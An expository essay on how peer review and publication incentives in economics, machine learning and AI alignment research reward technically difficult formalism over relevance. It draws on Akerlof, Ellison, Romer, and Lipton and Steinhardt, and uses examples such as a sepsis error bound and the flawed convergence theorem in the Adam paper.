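# How publication incentives reward impressive formalism over relevance

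## What the complaint is and how research gets judged

Researchers build careers on papers, and other researchers decide which papers count. Those judges can usually tell whether a proof is right and whether it took skill, but find it much harder to tell whether the result helps with the problem that prompted the work. Economists, theoretical computer scientists, machine learning researchers and people working on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have all complained that their fields therefore reward formalism, meaning definitions, equations, theorems and proofs, whether or not it is useful.

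When Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, was writing a paper early in his PhD, an experienced postdoc told him that it needed more equations. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a wider critique of how people in the field write, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) explain that the postdoc was not endorsing the system, only describing how reviewers tend to take equations, even barely decipherable ones, as a sign of technical depth. This is thin evidence, since it is one remembered conversation and records only what a postdoc believed about reviewers. The belief still matters, because authors who expect equations to impress reviewers will add them even if reviewers never cared.

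### Correct, difficult, relevant

The complaint depends on distinguishing three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a paper "strong". A paper is correct if its proofs have no gaps and its experiments support its claims. Technical difficulty is how much skill and labour the result visibly took, regardless of its usefulness. Relevance is how much the result, if correct, helps with the problem that motivated the work.

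An invented example shows how far they can come apart. A hospital uses a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and its doctors want to know how badly the model might do after the laboratory replaces its blood analysers. A theorist takes up the question and proves that the new error rate can be at most

old error rate + 12 × √(d/n),

where d is the number of measurements that the model uses and n is the number of patients in its training data. The best earlier bound had d in place of √d, so the added term was 12 × d/√n. Getting from one to the other takes thirty pages and an inequality that nobody had proved before. Every line is right.

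With the hospital's 400 measurements and 10,000 patients, the old added term is 12 × 4 = 48 and the new one is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. If the model was wrong 5% of the time before the switch, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 245% afterwards. Error rates can't exceed 100% anyway, so the hospital learns nothing from the new bound, even though the added term is twenty times smaller. A two-page note could instead report that refitting the model on the first 200 patients after the switch brings the error rate back to 5%. A competent student could do that work in a week and the hospital could act on it the next morning, but a reviewer looking for depth would not find any.

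The theorist can fairly reply that a result that is irrelevant today may become relevant later. If someone brings the constant down from 12 to 0.1, the same formula would guarantee an error rate of at most 7%, which is worth knowing. But a reviewer can check the thirty pages now, and can only guess whether anyone will ever reach 0.1.

### How a conference decides

In machine learning, most of the judging happens at conferences, which publish papers as well as hosting talks and posters. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest. Its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to upload a paper by a fixed deadline and limits the main text to nine pages, although proofs can go in an appendix outside that limit. Review is double-blind, which means that reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors do not learn who reviewed them. The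 reviewers are also researchers, and some have their own submissions in the same round.

Each reviewer marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 ("fairly confident") or lower includes a statement that the reviewer did not check the mathematics carefully, and only a 5 includes a statement that they did.

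None of the four marks measures relevance as defined above. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines put technical soundness under quality, so that mark covers correctness. Significance comes closest to relevance, but reviewers judge it by whether the results matter to the community, whether other researchers or practitioners are likely to use or build on them, and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. The sepsis theorem could score well on all three, since other theorists would use the new inequality and reviewers wouldn't have to check with the hospital.

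Under the NeurIPS (2026) timetable, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews, and authors saw them on 22 July. Authors then had five days for a rebuttal, a written reply to each review, in which they could report new results but could not revise the paper. Authors and reviewers discussed the paper for the next week, and the reviewers then discussed it for another week without the authors. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, leads these discussions and writes a meta-review that explains the decision. A senior area chair checks the decisions so that no batch gets easier treatment than another.

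The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52%), according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewing them took 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, or about one area chair for every 13 papers. The program chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale makes the process noisier and makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle a paper. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, operates on a similar scale. It accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

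So about three in four papers are rejected. One reviewer moving from 3 (borderline reject) to 4 (borderline accept) may decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, and if the postdoc was right about reviewers, a few extra equations would help in those cases.

### Journals and forums

Journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Annals of Statistics* accept papers on a rolling schedule, as NeurIPS (2026) notes in announcing a track for presenting such papers at the conference. Their editors can also send a paper back for revision and have the same referees review it again, sometimes more than once. Conference reviewers mostly get a single round. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that this makes them lenient towards papers with strong numerical results and weak arguments, since a rejected paper may be resubmitted to the next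 conference with its flaws intact. The journals' extra rounds take time, and Lipton and Steinhardt point out that publishing one paper in economics can take years. More rounds give referees more chances to catch an error, but it is less clear that a third reading of the sepsis proof would help anyone notice the 245%.

Alignment researchers can also publish on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety read and write, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a connected site for technical alignment research. Authors publish first, and readers then judge the work by voting and commenting. Votes add up to karma, which affects a post's visibility and its author's standing. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. In a statement reproduced in the EA Forum's entry on the site, its founders wrote that two decades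 earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought a forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Forum feedback is certainly faster than conference review, but whether it is more comprehensive depends on who reads the post. NeurIPS assigns reviewers to every submission that goes to review, including those with thirty pages of proof, and those reviewers are expected to give a verdict. Forum readers have no such obligation, and any who find the mathematics difficult can leave without commenting. But they also don't have to fill in a form with a box for originality, and can spend a whole comment on whether the post is relevant to the problem at all.

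### Agent foundations

Some of the sharpest comments of that kind concern agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on idealized agents that is meant to help align advanced AI. An agent is, roughly, anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions. Dovetail, a research group in this area, wants to help humanity get safely through the creation of powerful AI with foundational mathematics about what AI agents are, according to its mission statement in the LessWrong post *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*.

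The work looks unlike most machine learning. In *Agent foundations*, another LessWrong post, Alex Altair (2025) says that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He thinks about how the ideas might eventually apply to reality, and this guides which mathematics he pursues, but he has never thought that he needed an experiment next.

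The powerful agents that Altair wants to understand do not exist, and he thinks building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He wrote in August 2025 that existing AI models do not display the phenomenon in question. He thinks he needs understanding rather than more data, because what people already know contains the answers, much as a set of axioms contains its theorems. His favourite comparison is the theory of computation. He doubts that Alan Turing got past any obstacle in his 1936 paper by running an experiment, and he notes that people designed the first fully general programming languages before anyone had built a fully general computer.

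About a month later, the LessWrong page for Altair's post showed 114 points and 25 comments, and the highest-scoring comment, at 44 points, criticized the post. The anonymous commenter argued that experiments are how one finds out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. Researchers can already test their theories of agents on humans and current AI models, the commenter wrote, and a theory that explains nothing about either gives little reason to trust it about some future system. The commenter also thought the comparison to Turing was flattering, because computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful but forget the much larger amount that never did.

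Another commenter answered by listing ideas that began in thought, including information theory, Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test them, fixing some and discarding others. In a related discussion, *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, a defender argued that nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence before it exists, and that safety researchers often do useless experiments when they should be working on the important problems. So experiments can be irrelevant too, even when they are correct and took a lot of work.

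The critic seems to have the better argument about whether test cases are available, and Altair's claim about existing models gets harder to defend as AI systems do more on their own. The theorems could still be relevant, but if they weren't, little would happen to reveal it. In the sepsis case, anyone can put 400 and 10,000 into the formula and see that the bound excludes nothing. For a theorem about an idealized agent, there are often no such numbers to put in. Agent foundations is exposed to the complaint because other mathematicians can check its proofs as well as any others, but the relevance of a theorem is judged almost entirely by its author and a few interested readers.

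### A strong claim and a weak one

The complaint is about bad incentives, which are different from the lack of a check. Its strong form is that incentives cause irrelevant formalism. Researchers produce it because reviewers, venues and employers reward it, and would largely stop if the rewards changed. The weak form is that incentives influence choices at the margin. For example, an author adds a theorem to a method that already works, or a student with two promising projects picks the one that is sure to end in a proof. On this view, most of what they write would have been much the same without the pressure.

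The weak and strong claims need different evidence. The weak claim would be well supported if reviewers scored the same paper higher with equations than without, and if authors wrote accordingly. Supporting the strong claim also requires addressing other explanations. People who go into theory tend to like mathematics and have trained for years to do it. Some of them think, as Altair does, that the proofs will be useful later, and would presumably keep writing them even if no committee rewarded them.

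Agent foundations is a problem for the strong claim because its researchers prove theorems even though they have had their own forum since about 2015, where they can publish without a conference reviewer's approval. Conference reviewing therefore cannot be the only reason they do it. A broader version of the claim could still be true, since votes, grants and jobs are also rewards, and the people who give them may have their own reasons for being impressed by a proof.

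## Why evaluators fall back on difficulty

A reviewer of the sepsis theorem has to give a verdict without being able to tell whether a hospital will ever use the result. She can see that the proof took skill, even if she skips most of it.

A sensible reviewer relies more on the evidence she trusts. Authors notice what influences reviewers' decisions and spend their time on it. So a field can end up rewarding difficulty even if every reviewer is honest and none of them likes equations for their own sake.

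### A review in numbers

An invented example, with numbers that describe no real venue, shows how large the effect can be. Let H be a paper's hardness, meaning how precise and technically accomplished it is, and let I be its importance. Across papers both follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and they are independent, so a hard paper is no more likely than an easy one to be important. A paper's true value is

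value = I + 0.25 × H,

which makes a unit of importance worth four times as much as a unit of hardness.

The reviewer sees neither quantity directly. She gets a hardness signal h, which is H plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an importance signal i, which is I plus random error with a standard deviation of 2. How far she should trust a signal depends on how much of its variation comes from the papers and how much from the error. For hardness that share is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and for importance it is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. Her best estimates are therefore 0.8h and 0.2i. If a paper strikes her as very important, with i = 2, she should guess that its importance is only 0.4, because most papers that look so important to her owe it to her own error. Her best estimate of the paper's value is

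score = 0.2i + 0.25 × 0.8h = 0.2i + 0.2h.

The two signals get the same weight. Importance is worth four times as much as hardness and earns the same.

Suppose an author has a month left before the deadline and can raise either the paper's importance by 1 or its hardness by 1.5. Raising importance adds 0.2 to the expected score and 1 to the true value. Raising hardness adds 0.3 to the score but only 0.375 to the value. An author who wants to get in will choose hardness, and so will every other author who can add more hardness than importance in a month. But hardness is the better use of the time only for authors who can add more than four times as much of it. If all authors choose hardness, the ranking of the papers doesn't change, so the same people get in with less important papers.

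The distortion also affects which papers the venue picks. If it accepts the top quarter by score, the accepted papers average 0.51 above the mean in both importance and hardness. A reviewer who could see both perfectly would pick papers averaging 1.23 above the mean in importance and 0.31 above it in hardness.

If reviewers ignore hardness when judging a fixed pile of papers, the average value of the accepted papers falls from 0.64 to 0.57, because they have discarded their only reliable evidence. A better rule would weight the importance signal four times as heavily as the hardness signal. Authors would then face the right trade-off, and the average value would fall only to 0.60. But once authors have spent their month on the papers, a reviewer can still make a better selection by returning to equal weights. For the rule to work, she would have to accept a worse selection now so that authors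 write better papers later.

### Difficulty as evidence of ability

In the example, hardness is no evidence of importance. Many reviewers would probably disagree, because they think people who can prove hard theorems also tend to choose good problems. If they are right, hardness should count for more than it does in the example.

Difficulty can be evidence of an author's ability because it is a costly signal, one that less able people would need too much time or effort to produce. Suppose the new inequality in the sepsis paper would take a strong theorist three months and a weaker one two years, and that either would give up to a year of work for the publication. Only the strong theorist will attempt it, so anyone who sees the proof can infer that its author is good, even if they don't care about sepsis. The inference would fail if everyone could produce such proofs quickly.

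A hiring committee can use a paper's difficulty as evidence of its author's ability. A reviewer's job is to judge the paper, and under double-blind review she isn't supposed to know who wrote it. But many reviewers also teach, and they spend much of the year grading work whose purpose is to show what the student can do. They probably carry some of that habit into their reviews.

Difficulty also works as a signal only if evaluators can see it. An author who spends another six months cutting a thirty-page proof to two pages has done something harder and more useful, but has removed most of the visible evidence of that difficulty. Authors therefore have a reason to leave a proof long, besides the work of shortening it.

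### Hard topics and soft topics

*Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof, 2020) argues that economics rewards "hard" research and penalizes "soft" research, on a scale with physics at the hard end and history at the soft end. As a result, economists neglect important problems that they can't easily approach in a hard way, which Akerlof calls sins of omission.

Akerlof uses "hard" to mean precise. He counts quantitative analysis as harder than qualitative analysis, and mathematical models as harder than theory in words. He also counts claims about causes as harder than claims about correlation, so he ranks causal identification, the attempt to establish that one thing brought about another, as especially hard. A bias toward hardness therefore rewards demanding technique in general, whether or not it involves a theorem. An economist with a clever natural experiment benefits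 too, and may feel the same temptation to choose questions because the technique can answer them.

A hard topic in this sense may be easy to work on. In *Sins of Omission*, slides for a talk in Edinburgh, Akerlof (2017) describes incentives that draw economists towards problems that are easy to pursue and away from difficult ones. He calls this a multitasking problem, a term from the economics of incentives. People who divide their effort among several tasks will shift it towards the ones that bring a reward. If a school pays its teachers by test results, they will spend more time on test practice and less on whatever the tests miss, even if they care about both.

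The 2020 paper presents a simple model of this. A researcher chooses among topics that differ in hardness and importance, and among the best available topics, the harder ones are less important. She values both qualities but gives hardness more weight than is good for society, so she picks a topic that is harder and less important than the ideal one. When everyone chooses this way, a group of important, soft topics goes unstudied.

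The model takes the extra weight on hardness as given, and Akerlof offers three reasons for it. He considers rank the main motive. Economists see themselves as at or near the top of the social sciences, and he thinks they protect this position by staying precise. That is hard to test, and someone with a stack of papers to review seems unlikely to be thinking much about how economics ranks among the sciences.

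His argument about the evaluation process is closer to the invented review above. Committees hand out most academic rewards, and most or all members usually have to agree before giving a scarce one. They can agree on whether a paper is precise because precision is fairly well defined, but importance is vague, and people tend to inflate the importance of their own work and play down that of others. Some made-up figures show how requiring agreement favors hard papers. Suppose a single referee has a 95% chance of recognizing a hard paper as hard and a 70% chance of finding a soft paper important. If three referees judge independently and all must agree, the hard paper passes 86% of the time and the soft one 34% of the time.

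Akerlof expects the bias to get worse as rewards get scarcer. He cites figures showing that the five leading economics journals accepted about 6% of submissions around 2010, down from 15% about thirty years earlier. By this reasoning, NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submissions, should be under less pressure than those journals.

The remaining reason is selection into the profession. The more a discipline rewards difficulty, the more it attracts people who already like difficult work. Akerlof mentions that the economist Greg Mankiw advised applicants to doctoral programmes to take mathematics courses until it hurt, although Mankiw thought that admissions committees overvalued mathematics. Once people with this taste hold influential posts such as journal editorships, they choose harder papers, and the rewards favour difficulty even more. This feedback makes incentives hard to separate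 from preferences, because the rewards in one decade help determine who gives them out in the next.

Akerlof also expects the bias to work against new ideas. Researchers in an established line of work can borrow its terms and methods to make their claims precise. Someone with a new idea has to build those tools as well, and journals may reject the work for lack of rigour. A discipline that accepts only hard tests of its theories also excludes case studies, which can show what people were trying to do and why.

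One of Akerlof's examples is the financial crisis of 2008. According to the 2017 slides, macroeconomists started from a standard model of the whole economy and studied one departure from it at a time, keeping everything else simple so that each effect would be clear, but the crisis came from several departures interacting. Statistics wouldn't have helped much either, because the danger lay in a few large institutions whose failure could set off a wave of forced sales. There were therefore few cases to analyse, and managers who took excessive risks had reasons to hide them. Akerlof thinks the problem called for something closer to forensic work, and that economists had little incentive to do it.

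The example shows that the standard methods left a gap, but people can miss a crisis for many reasons, and forensic work might have missed this one too. The figures in the 2020 paper show that young economists need publications badly enough to write what journals want, but they don't show that journals want hardness. Akerlof acknowledges that there are no statistics on how expectations about journals affect what people choose to work on.

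### How referees' standards drift

Akerlof modelled his researcher in the spirit of an earlier theory by Glenn Ellison, an MIT economist who wanted to know why papers had become so long and so slow to publish. Ellison's *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (2002) compared journals across many fields. In *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, the average article grew from 14.8 pages in 1975 to 31.1 in 1999, and the average time from submission to final resubmission rose from 9.3 months to 26.3. In the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, the length grew from 12 pages to 29 and the time from 10.4 months to 21. Ellison also notes that Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling", the 1973 article behind the idea of a costly signal, cites two references.

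In Ellison's theory, papers have two kinds of quality: q is the importance of the main ideas, and r is everything that authors typically improve in revision, such as generality, robustness checks, extensions and discussion of related work. Akerlof treats r as equivalent to hardness, but the two only partly match. Ellison's working paper (2000) describes r as craftsmanship and polish, and the published paper also includes clearer exposition in r, so a referee who asks for a shorter, plainer proof is asking for more r too.

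The profession considers a paper worth publishing if

αq + (1 − α)r ≥ z,

where α is the weight on ideas and z is the overall standard. Each author has a fixed amount of time and first decides how much of it to spend on the idea. That fixes q, though with some luck involved. The referee then tells the author how much r the paper needs, and the author can use the remaining time on revisions. Finally, the editor accepts as many papers as the journal has room for.

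In one of Ellison's examples, α is 0.5 and the journal has room for 30% of papers. This makes z about 0.504, so a paper gets in if its q and r add up to at least 1.008. Authors spend 83% of their time on ideas and keep 17% for revisions, which is enough for an r between 0.33 and 0.53. A paper with a q of 0.8 needs an r of only 0.21 and is sure to get in. One with a q of 0.6 needs an r of 0.41, so its author revises as much as possible and succeeds about 60% of the time. A paper with a q below 0.48 can't get in, so its author doesn't revise it. The papers that narrowly miss are on average more polished than those that get in, because their authors used all their revision time while people with better ideas could stop early.

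This setup does not determine α. A profession could put almost all the weight on ideas or almost all on polish, and either norm would sustain itself as long as everyone expected it. Ellison then asks what happens when referees have to learn the norm from the revisions other referees demand of them and from whether the editor accepts the papers they refereed.

If referees judge their own work accurately, any such norm doesn't change. But suppose that authors slightly overrate their own papers. When a referee asks for improvements, the author thinks the paper was already better than it was, and concludes that the profession's standard is higher than it is. She then applies this higher standard when she referees other papers. Too few papers meet it, so the editor, who has an issue to fill, accepts some that the referee thought fell short. These are mostly highly polished papers with modest ideas,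 since papers with excellent ideas were getting in anyway. The referee correctly concludes that the overall standard is a little lower than she thought. She also wrongly concludes that polish counts for more than she thought, and once everyone makes the same mistake, polish does count for more.

Each step is tiny in Ellison's simulation, where authors overrate the r of their papers by 0.01. The weight on q, α, takes about 200 rounds of writing and refereeing to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A unit of q counts as much as four units of r at the start, but only as much as two thirds of a unit by the end. The drift stops when α reaches about 0.34. At that point, however good an idea is, its author can't be certain that enough revision will get it published.

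The speed of the drift depends on settings that Ellison chose for convenience, so the 200 rounds aren't a forecast. He also concedes that many small changes to the model would remove the drift, and invites readers to consider whether he has left out something more important than overconfidence. On the other hand, anything else that keeps referees asking for slightly too much would have the same effect as overconfidence, such as padding their lists of demands to look thorough to the editor.

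Conferences fit this account less well than journals. Ellison expects the drift to begin once revising and resubmitting becomes common, but NeurIPS gives authors five days to reply to reviews and no chance to revise. Still, authors can add appendices before submitting and more material before trying the next conference, and they presumably learn what to add from earlier reviews.

### Why an editor would go along

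Referees may drift toward judging papers by difficulty, but editors see the whole journal and want people to read it. They seem to have little reason to choose a hard, unimportant paper over an easy, important one.

Editors may neither prefer difficulty nor stop referees from rewarding it. In Ellison's model, editors only raise or lower the acceptance standard until the issue is full, and leave the weighing of q and r to the referees. He thinks this describes many busy editors well and explains why economists keep submitting 50-page papers full of extensions to editors who claim to hate them.

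Editors may also worry about blame. If a journal publishes an argument in plain words and the idea turns out to be silly, anyone can see it, and people will remember who accepted the paper. A correct theorem that nobody needs is safer for the editor, because few readers get past the second page and the paper is soon forgotten. Suppose one in ten bold, informal papers becomes a classic and the other nine embarrass the journal. Publishing all ten may be very good for the field, but the editor will probably hear about the nine while still in the job, and the classic may take twenty years to be recognized.

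Caution makes more sense for editors who doubt their own judgement, as people often should when judging work outside their speciality. They can avoid relying on that judgement by checking that a paper is technically accomplished. This argument assumes that readers blame editors for failures more than they credit them for successes. An editor remembered only for the best papers would have good reason to take risks.

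These are guesses about motives. An essay on academic publishing from the US Social Science Research Council offers a similar explanation, though it also rests on an impression. According to the essay, a paper that takes few theoretical or methodological risks is more likely to please reviewers and editors than a bold and interesting one. Difficulty is only one way to satisfy that preference for safety, and a routine paper with a familiar structure would satisfy it as well.

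An editor may also treat publication as a prize for effort and feel that an easy paper hasn't earned it. If two pages of algebra replace twenty pages of advanced analysis, readers are better off, but the author may seem to have got lucky.

### Difficulty as a fair standard

Treating publication as a prize can be reasonable. Ellison describes a referee who recommends rejecting a paper with a very good idea and little polish, despite thinking it better than others the journal publishes. The referee's reason is that a good idea doesn't excuse its author from improvements that everyone else has to make. Authors can plan around a rule that applies to everyone, but if referees waived it whenever an idea excited them, authors would have to guess what excites referees.

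A checkable standard can also limit favouritism. A referee who wants to help a friend can call the friend's paper important, and nobody can prove otherwise. It is much harder to get a false proof accepted, or to reject a correct one from an unknown university by claiming that it has a gap. This is probably the best argument for giving difficulty some weight, but in the invented review above the protection is slight. If a referee inflates the importance signal of a friend's paper by 2, the paper rises by 0.8 standard deviations of the score under equal weights, and by 0.89 if importance counts four times as heavily as hardness. The difference is small because the importance signal is so noisy that it accounts for most of the differences between scores even under equal weights.

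Referees can also favour some researchers over others through what they demand. They can check whether a proof is correct, but whether a paper is difficult or general enough is a matter of opinion, and they can always ask for one more extension. Ellison mentions that competitive or spiteful referees could hold back rivals by asking for slightly more than the norm, keeping the excess small enough to hide the motive.

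Economics seems to combine hard standards with a steep hierarchy, which is some evidence against the idea that difficulty protects outsiders well. *Hierarchy in economics and its implications* describes a discipline in which five journals dominate and economists from top-ranked departments are heavily overrepresented among authors. It argues that this hierarchy favours conservative work, restricts criticism between economists and discourages novel research. Difficulty may still offer outsiders some protection, because economics might be even more clannish with easier standards, and the top departments may simply hire the people who write the best papers.

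The case against vague prose is stronger. Unless the mathematics is there only for show, precision makes a useless claim easier to expose. If a theorist writes that the sepsis model "should remain reasonably accurate" after the hospital replaces its analysers, nobody can check the claim. Writing the formula instead lets readers test it, which is how the 245% comes to light.

This argument supports precision, though, not technical difficulty. The two-page note on refitting the model is as precise as the thirty-page proof, since it gives the number of patients and the error rate. An evaluator can keep out vague work by requiring exact claims, without giving extra credit for the labour behind them. This is easy to miss because Akerlof uses "hard" to mean precise, while in everyday speech it means laborious.

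Some evidence also suggests that the extra work makes papers more useful. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2024), in *Publishing Economics*, found that an additional round of resubmission at the top economics journals brings a paper more citations. But among resubmitted papers, those whose authors spent more time on revisions had less scholarly impact, and extra time at the journal brought no benefit. So at least some of the work referees demand seems worthwhile, although citations mainly measure use by other researchers, who may share the referees' tastes.

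## How mathematics is used to impress in machine learning papers

The extra work that referees demand can improve a paper, but some mathematics only makes a paper's claims look better supported than they are. Critics in machine learning call this mathiness, a word they took from the economist Paul Romer. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) describes a style that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves the links between them loose. Readers see an English sentence next to a proof and assume that the proof supports it.

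### Romer's complaint about economics

One of Romer's examples is *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, in which Lucas and Moll (2014) model an economy where people divide their time between producing goods with what they already know and meeting others who may have better ideas. Growth settles at a positive rate, γ, if there is initially no upper limit to how productive the best ideas are. This is a strong assumption, because it means that somebody already knows every idea the economy will ever use. Lucas and Moll therefore offer another interpretation, which they call "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out limited but new knowledge arrives at a very low rate, β.

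Romer objects that the two are not equivalent for anyone who could actually observe them. Suppose, to simplify his argument, that the second economy doesn't grow at all until the new knowledge arrives, and grows at 2% a year from then on. If the wait is a million years, an economist who measures growth after 200 years finds none, while the first economy has been growing at 2% all along. Writing g(β, T) for the second economy's growth rate at date T, the result depends on which limit comes first:

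- let T go to infinity and then β to zero, and growth is γ;
- let β go to zero and then T to infinity, and growth is 0.

Lucas and Moll used the first order, which suits their claim. Romer says he and others told them about the problem before the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper, but they left the passage in.

Lucas's answer is known only second-hand. In *Romer v. Lucas* (2015), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, another economist reports that Lucas told Romer he could have derived the result in a more roundabout way. The blogger, who did not know the mathematics in dispute, thought Lucas should have mentioned the other derivation in the paper but considered the omission a minor offence.

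In *in after mathiness of discontent*, the economist David Andolfatto (2015) defends a different paper by Lucas, in which Romer had objected to a claim made only in words. Andolfatto replies that this is an opinion about the use of English, and that Romer should have criticized the model's logic or its fit to the data. But Romer is complaining about the use of English, because a model can be consistent while the sentences around it claim things it doesn't imply.

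The charge is harder to settle when it concerns how well a model's terms match the world. Romer criticizes McGrattan and Prescott for adding an input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement. He contrasts it with "human capital", which he thinks economists tied firmly to data. In the Noahpinion post *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), Noah Smith sees little difference, since nobody can measure human capital cleanly either. He thinks mathematics in these parts of economics has long been a storytelling aid, and possibly a signal of intellectual ability.

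Romer blames factions more than a taste for difficult mathematics. He thinks the economists he criticizes are defending models in which firms take market prices as given, and that mathiness lets them do this without winning the argument. His paper is therefore better evidence that loose mathematics passes review than that reviewers like it.

Romer also predicts that readers who have wasted enough time on mathiness will stop taking any mathematical paper seriously, and that authors will stop doing the work that real theory requires. His model is Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they pay less for all of them and the owners of good cars stop selling. Romer's prediction seems to contradict the postdoc who told Lipton to add equations, because it implies that equations would count against a paper rather than in its favour. Both could be right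 if readers have grown suspicious while reviewers, who have to reach a verdict quickly, are still impressed.

### The same habit in machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt count mathiness among four habits that they think are spreading in machine learning. The other three are presenting speculation as explanation, choosing terms that suggest more than the results support, and failing to find out which part of a method produced an improvement. In one case, more careful tuning produced a series of gains that researchers had credited to new and complicated network designs. A design hardly changed since 1997 did best once someone tuned it properly. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors may use both complicated models and fancy mathematics because reviewers want technical novelty.

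Lipton and Steinhardt take their definition of mathiness from Romer, but quote only the part about loose links between words and symbols. Romer's definition also covered loose links between theory and data, though in a later blog post, *Valid criticism of things I've written about mathiness*, he agreed with a critic that he should have dropped that part. Lipton and Steinhardt also widen the term to include mathematics that is there to impress, even if it doesn't mislead anyone about what follows from what.

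Lipton and Steinhardt's clearest case is the spurious theorem, which may be correct but does not support the paper's main claims. Authors include it to lend authority to their experiments. Steinhardt gives an example from his own paper on a learning algorithm, which discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains", random processes designed so that their starting point quickly stops mattering. He and Lipton now say that the discussion has limited relevance to the algorithm but might give readers a sense of theoretical depth.

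Another problem is that readers sometimes can't tell whether a claim is a theorem. Training a neural network means searching for settings that make its error small, and researchers used to worry about getting stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the error worse. One influential paper argued that the difficulty comes instead from saddle points, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. As part of its evidence, it cited work in statistical physics and said that in high dimensions all local minima are likely to have an error very close to the lowest possible. This could mean that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that it is small for typical values. Lipton and Steinhardt think the claim is at least partly the second, but they can't be sure without a stated theorem. They add that the paper states and tests its broader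 point about saddle points more clearly.

Authors also cite real theorems that don't bear on their argument. The usual example is the no free lunch theorem, roughly that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Researchers cite it to excuse methods without guarantees. But nobody needs a method that works on every possible problem, and the theorem does not rule out guarantees for the problems people have.

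A paper can use a lot of mathematics and still be relevant. Lipton and Steinhardt praise a long paper on counterfactual reasoning (asking what would have happened if a system had acted differently) for connecting its mathematics to practical problems in online advertising.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not measure how often papers use mathematics to impress. They chose their examples by hand, preferring their own papers and those of established researchers to avoid embarrassing students. They say that a theorem in the paper on Adam shows how ubiquitous the problem is, but one paper, even a famous one, can't show that.

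### What happened to Adam's theorem

Adam is an optimizer, a procedure that trains a neural network by changing its parameters in small steps. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2015, and it became one of the standard ways to train neural networks. At each step an optimizer computes the gradient, the slope of the loss (the measure of error), and moves each parameter downhill. Adam also adjusts the size of the move. For each parameter it keeps a running average of squared gradients,

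v(new) = β₂ × v(old) + (1 − β₂) × gradient²,

and divides by the square root of v, so that a parameter with large recent gradients doesn't take enormous steps. The constant β₂ determines how long the average remembers, and Kingma and Ba recommended 0.999. Adam normally also averages the gradients themselves, but the argument below works without that.

Besides experiments, the Adam paper contained a theorem about convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is also a global one. The theorem bounds regret, the difference between the total loss of Adam's choices and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. According to the theorem, regret over T steps grows no faster than √T if the gradients stay bounded and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The average regret per step would then fall to zero, so in the long run Adam would do as well as the best fixed choice.

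Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar disproved this in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018) with an example that has a single parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step, where C is any number above 2, and −x on the other two. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1, but Adam goes to x = +1, the worst choice.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with C = 3. Reddi, Kale and Kumar set β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here, so that Adam forgets quickly. Once v has settled into a repeating pattern, each round of three steps looks like this:

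| Loss | Gradient | √v | Move, in units of the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | 1.05 to the left |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | 0.76 to the right |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | 0.97 to the right |

Without the division, x would move 3 to the left and 2 to the right each round and end up at −1. Adam divides the large gradient by a large number, but that gradient's effect on the divisor has mostly faded by the time the small ones arrive. So x moves 0.68 to the right each round until it reaches +1. There it loses 1 per round, while the best choice would gain 1, so the average regret never falls to zero.

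The original proof assumed that a quantity involving v could only grow from step to step, but v can shrink. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the largest value √v has reached so far. In the example, AMSGrad divides all three gradients by about 2.86, so x moves 0.35 to the left each round.

Later results are more favorable to the original Adam. With the recommended β₂ of 0.999, v barely changes within a round, and x moves about 0.52 to the left, as it should. The theorem still fails, because someone who knows β₂ can always design a problem on which Adam fails. Suppose the gradient is 10,000 once every 10,000 steps and −1 the rest of the time. The best choice is still −1, but in each cycle Adam moves about 32 step sizes to the left and 900 to the right.

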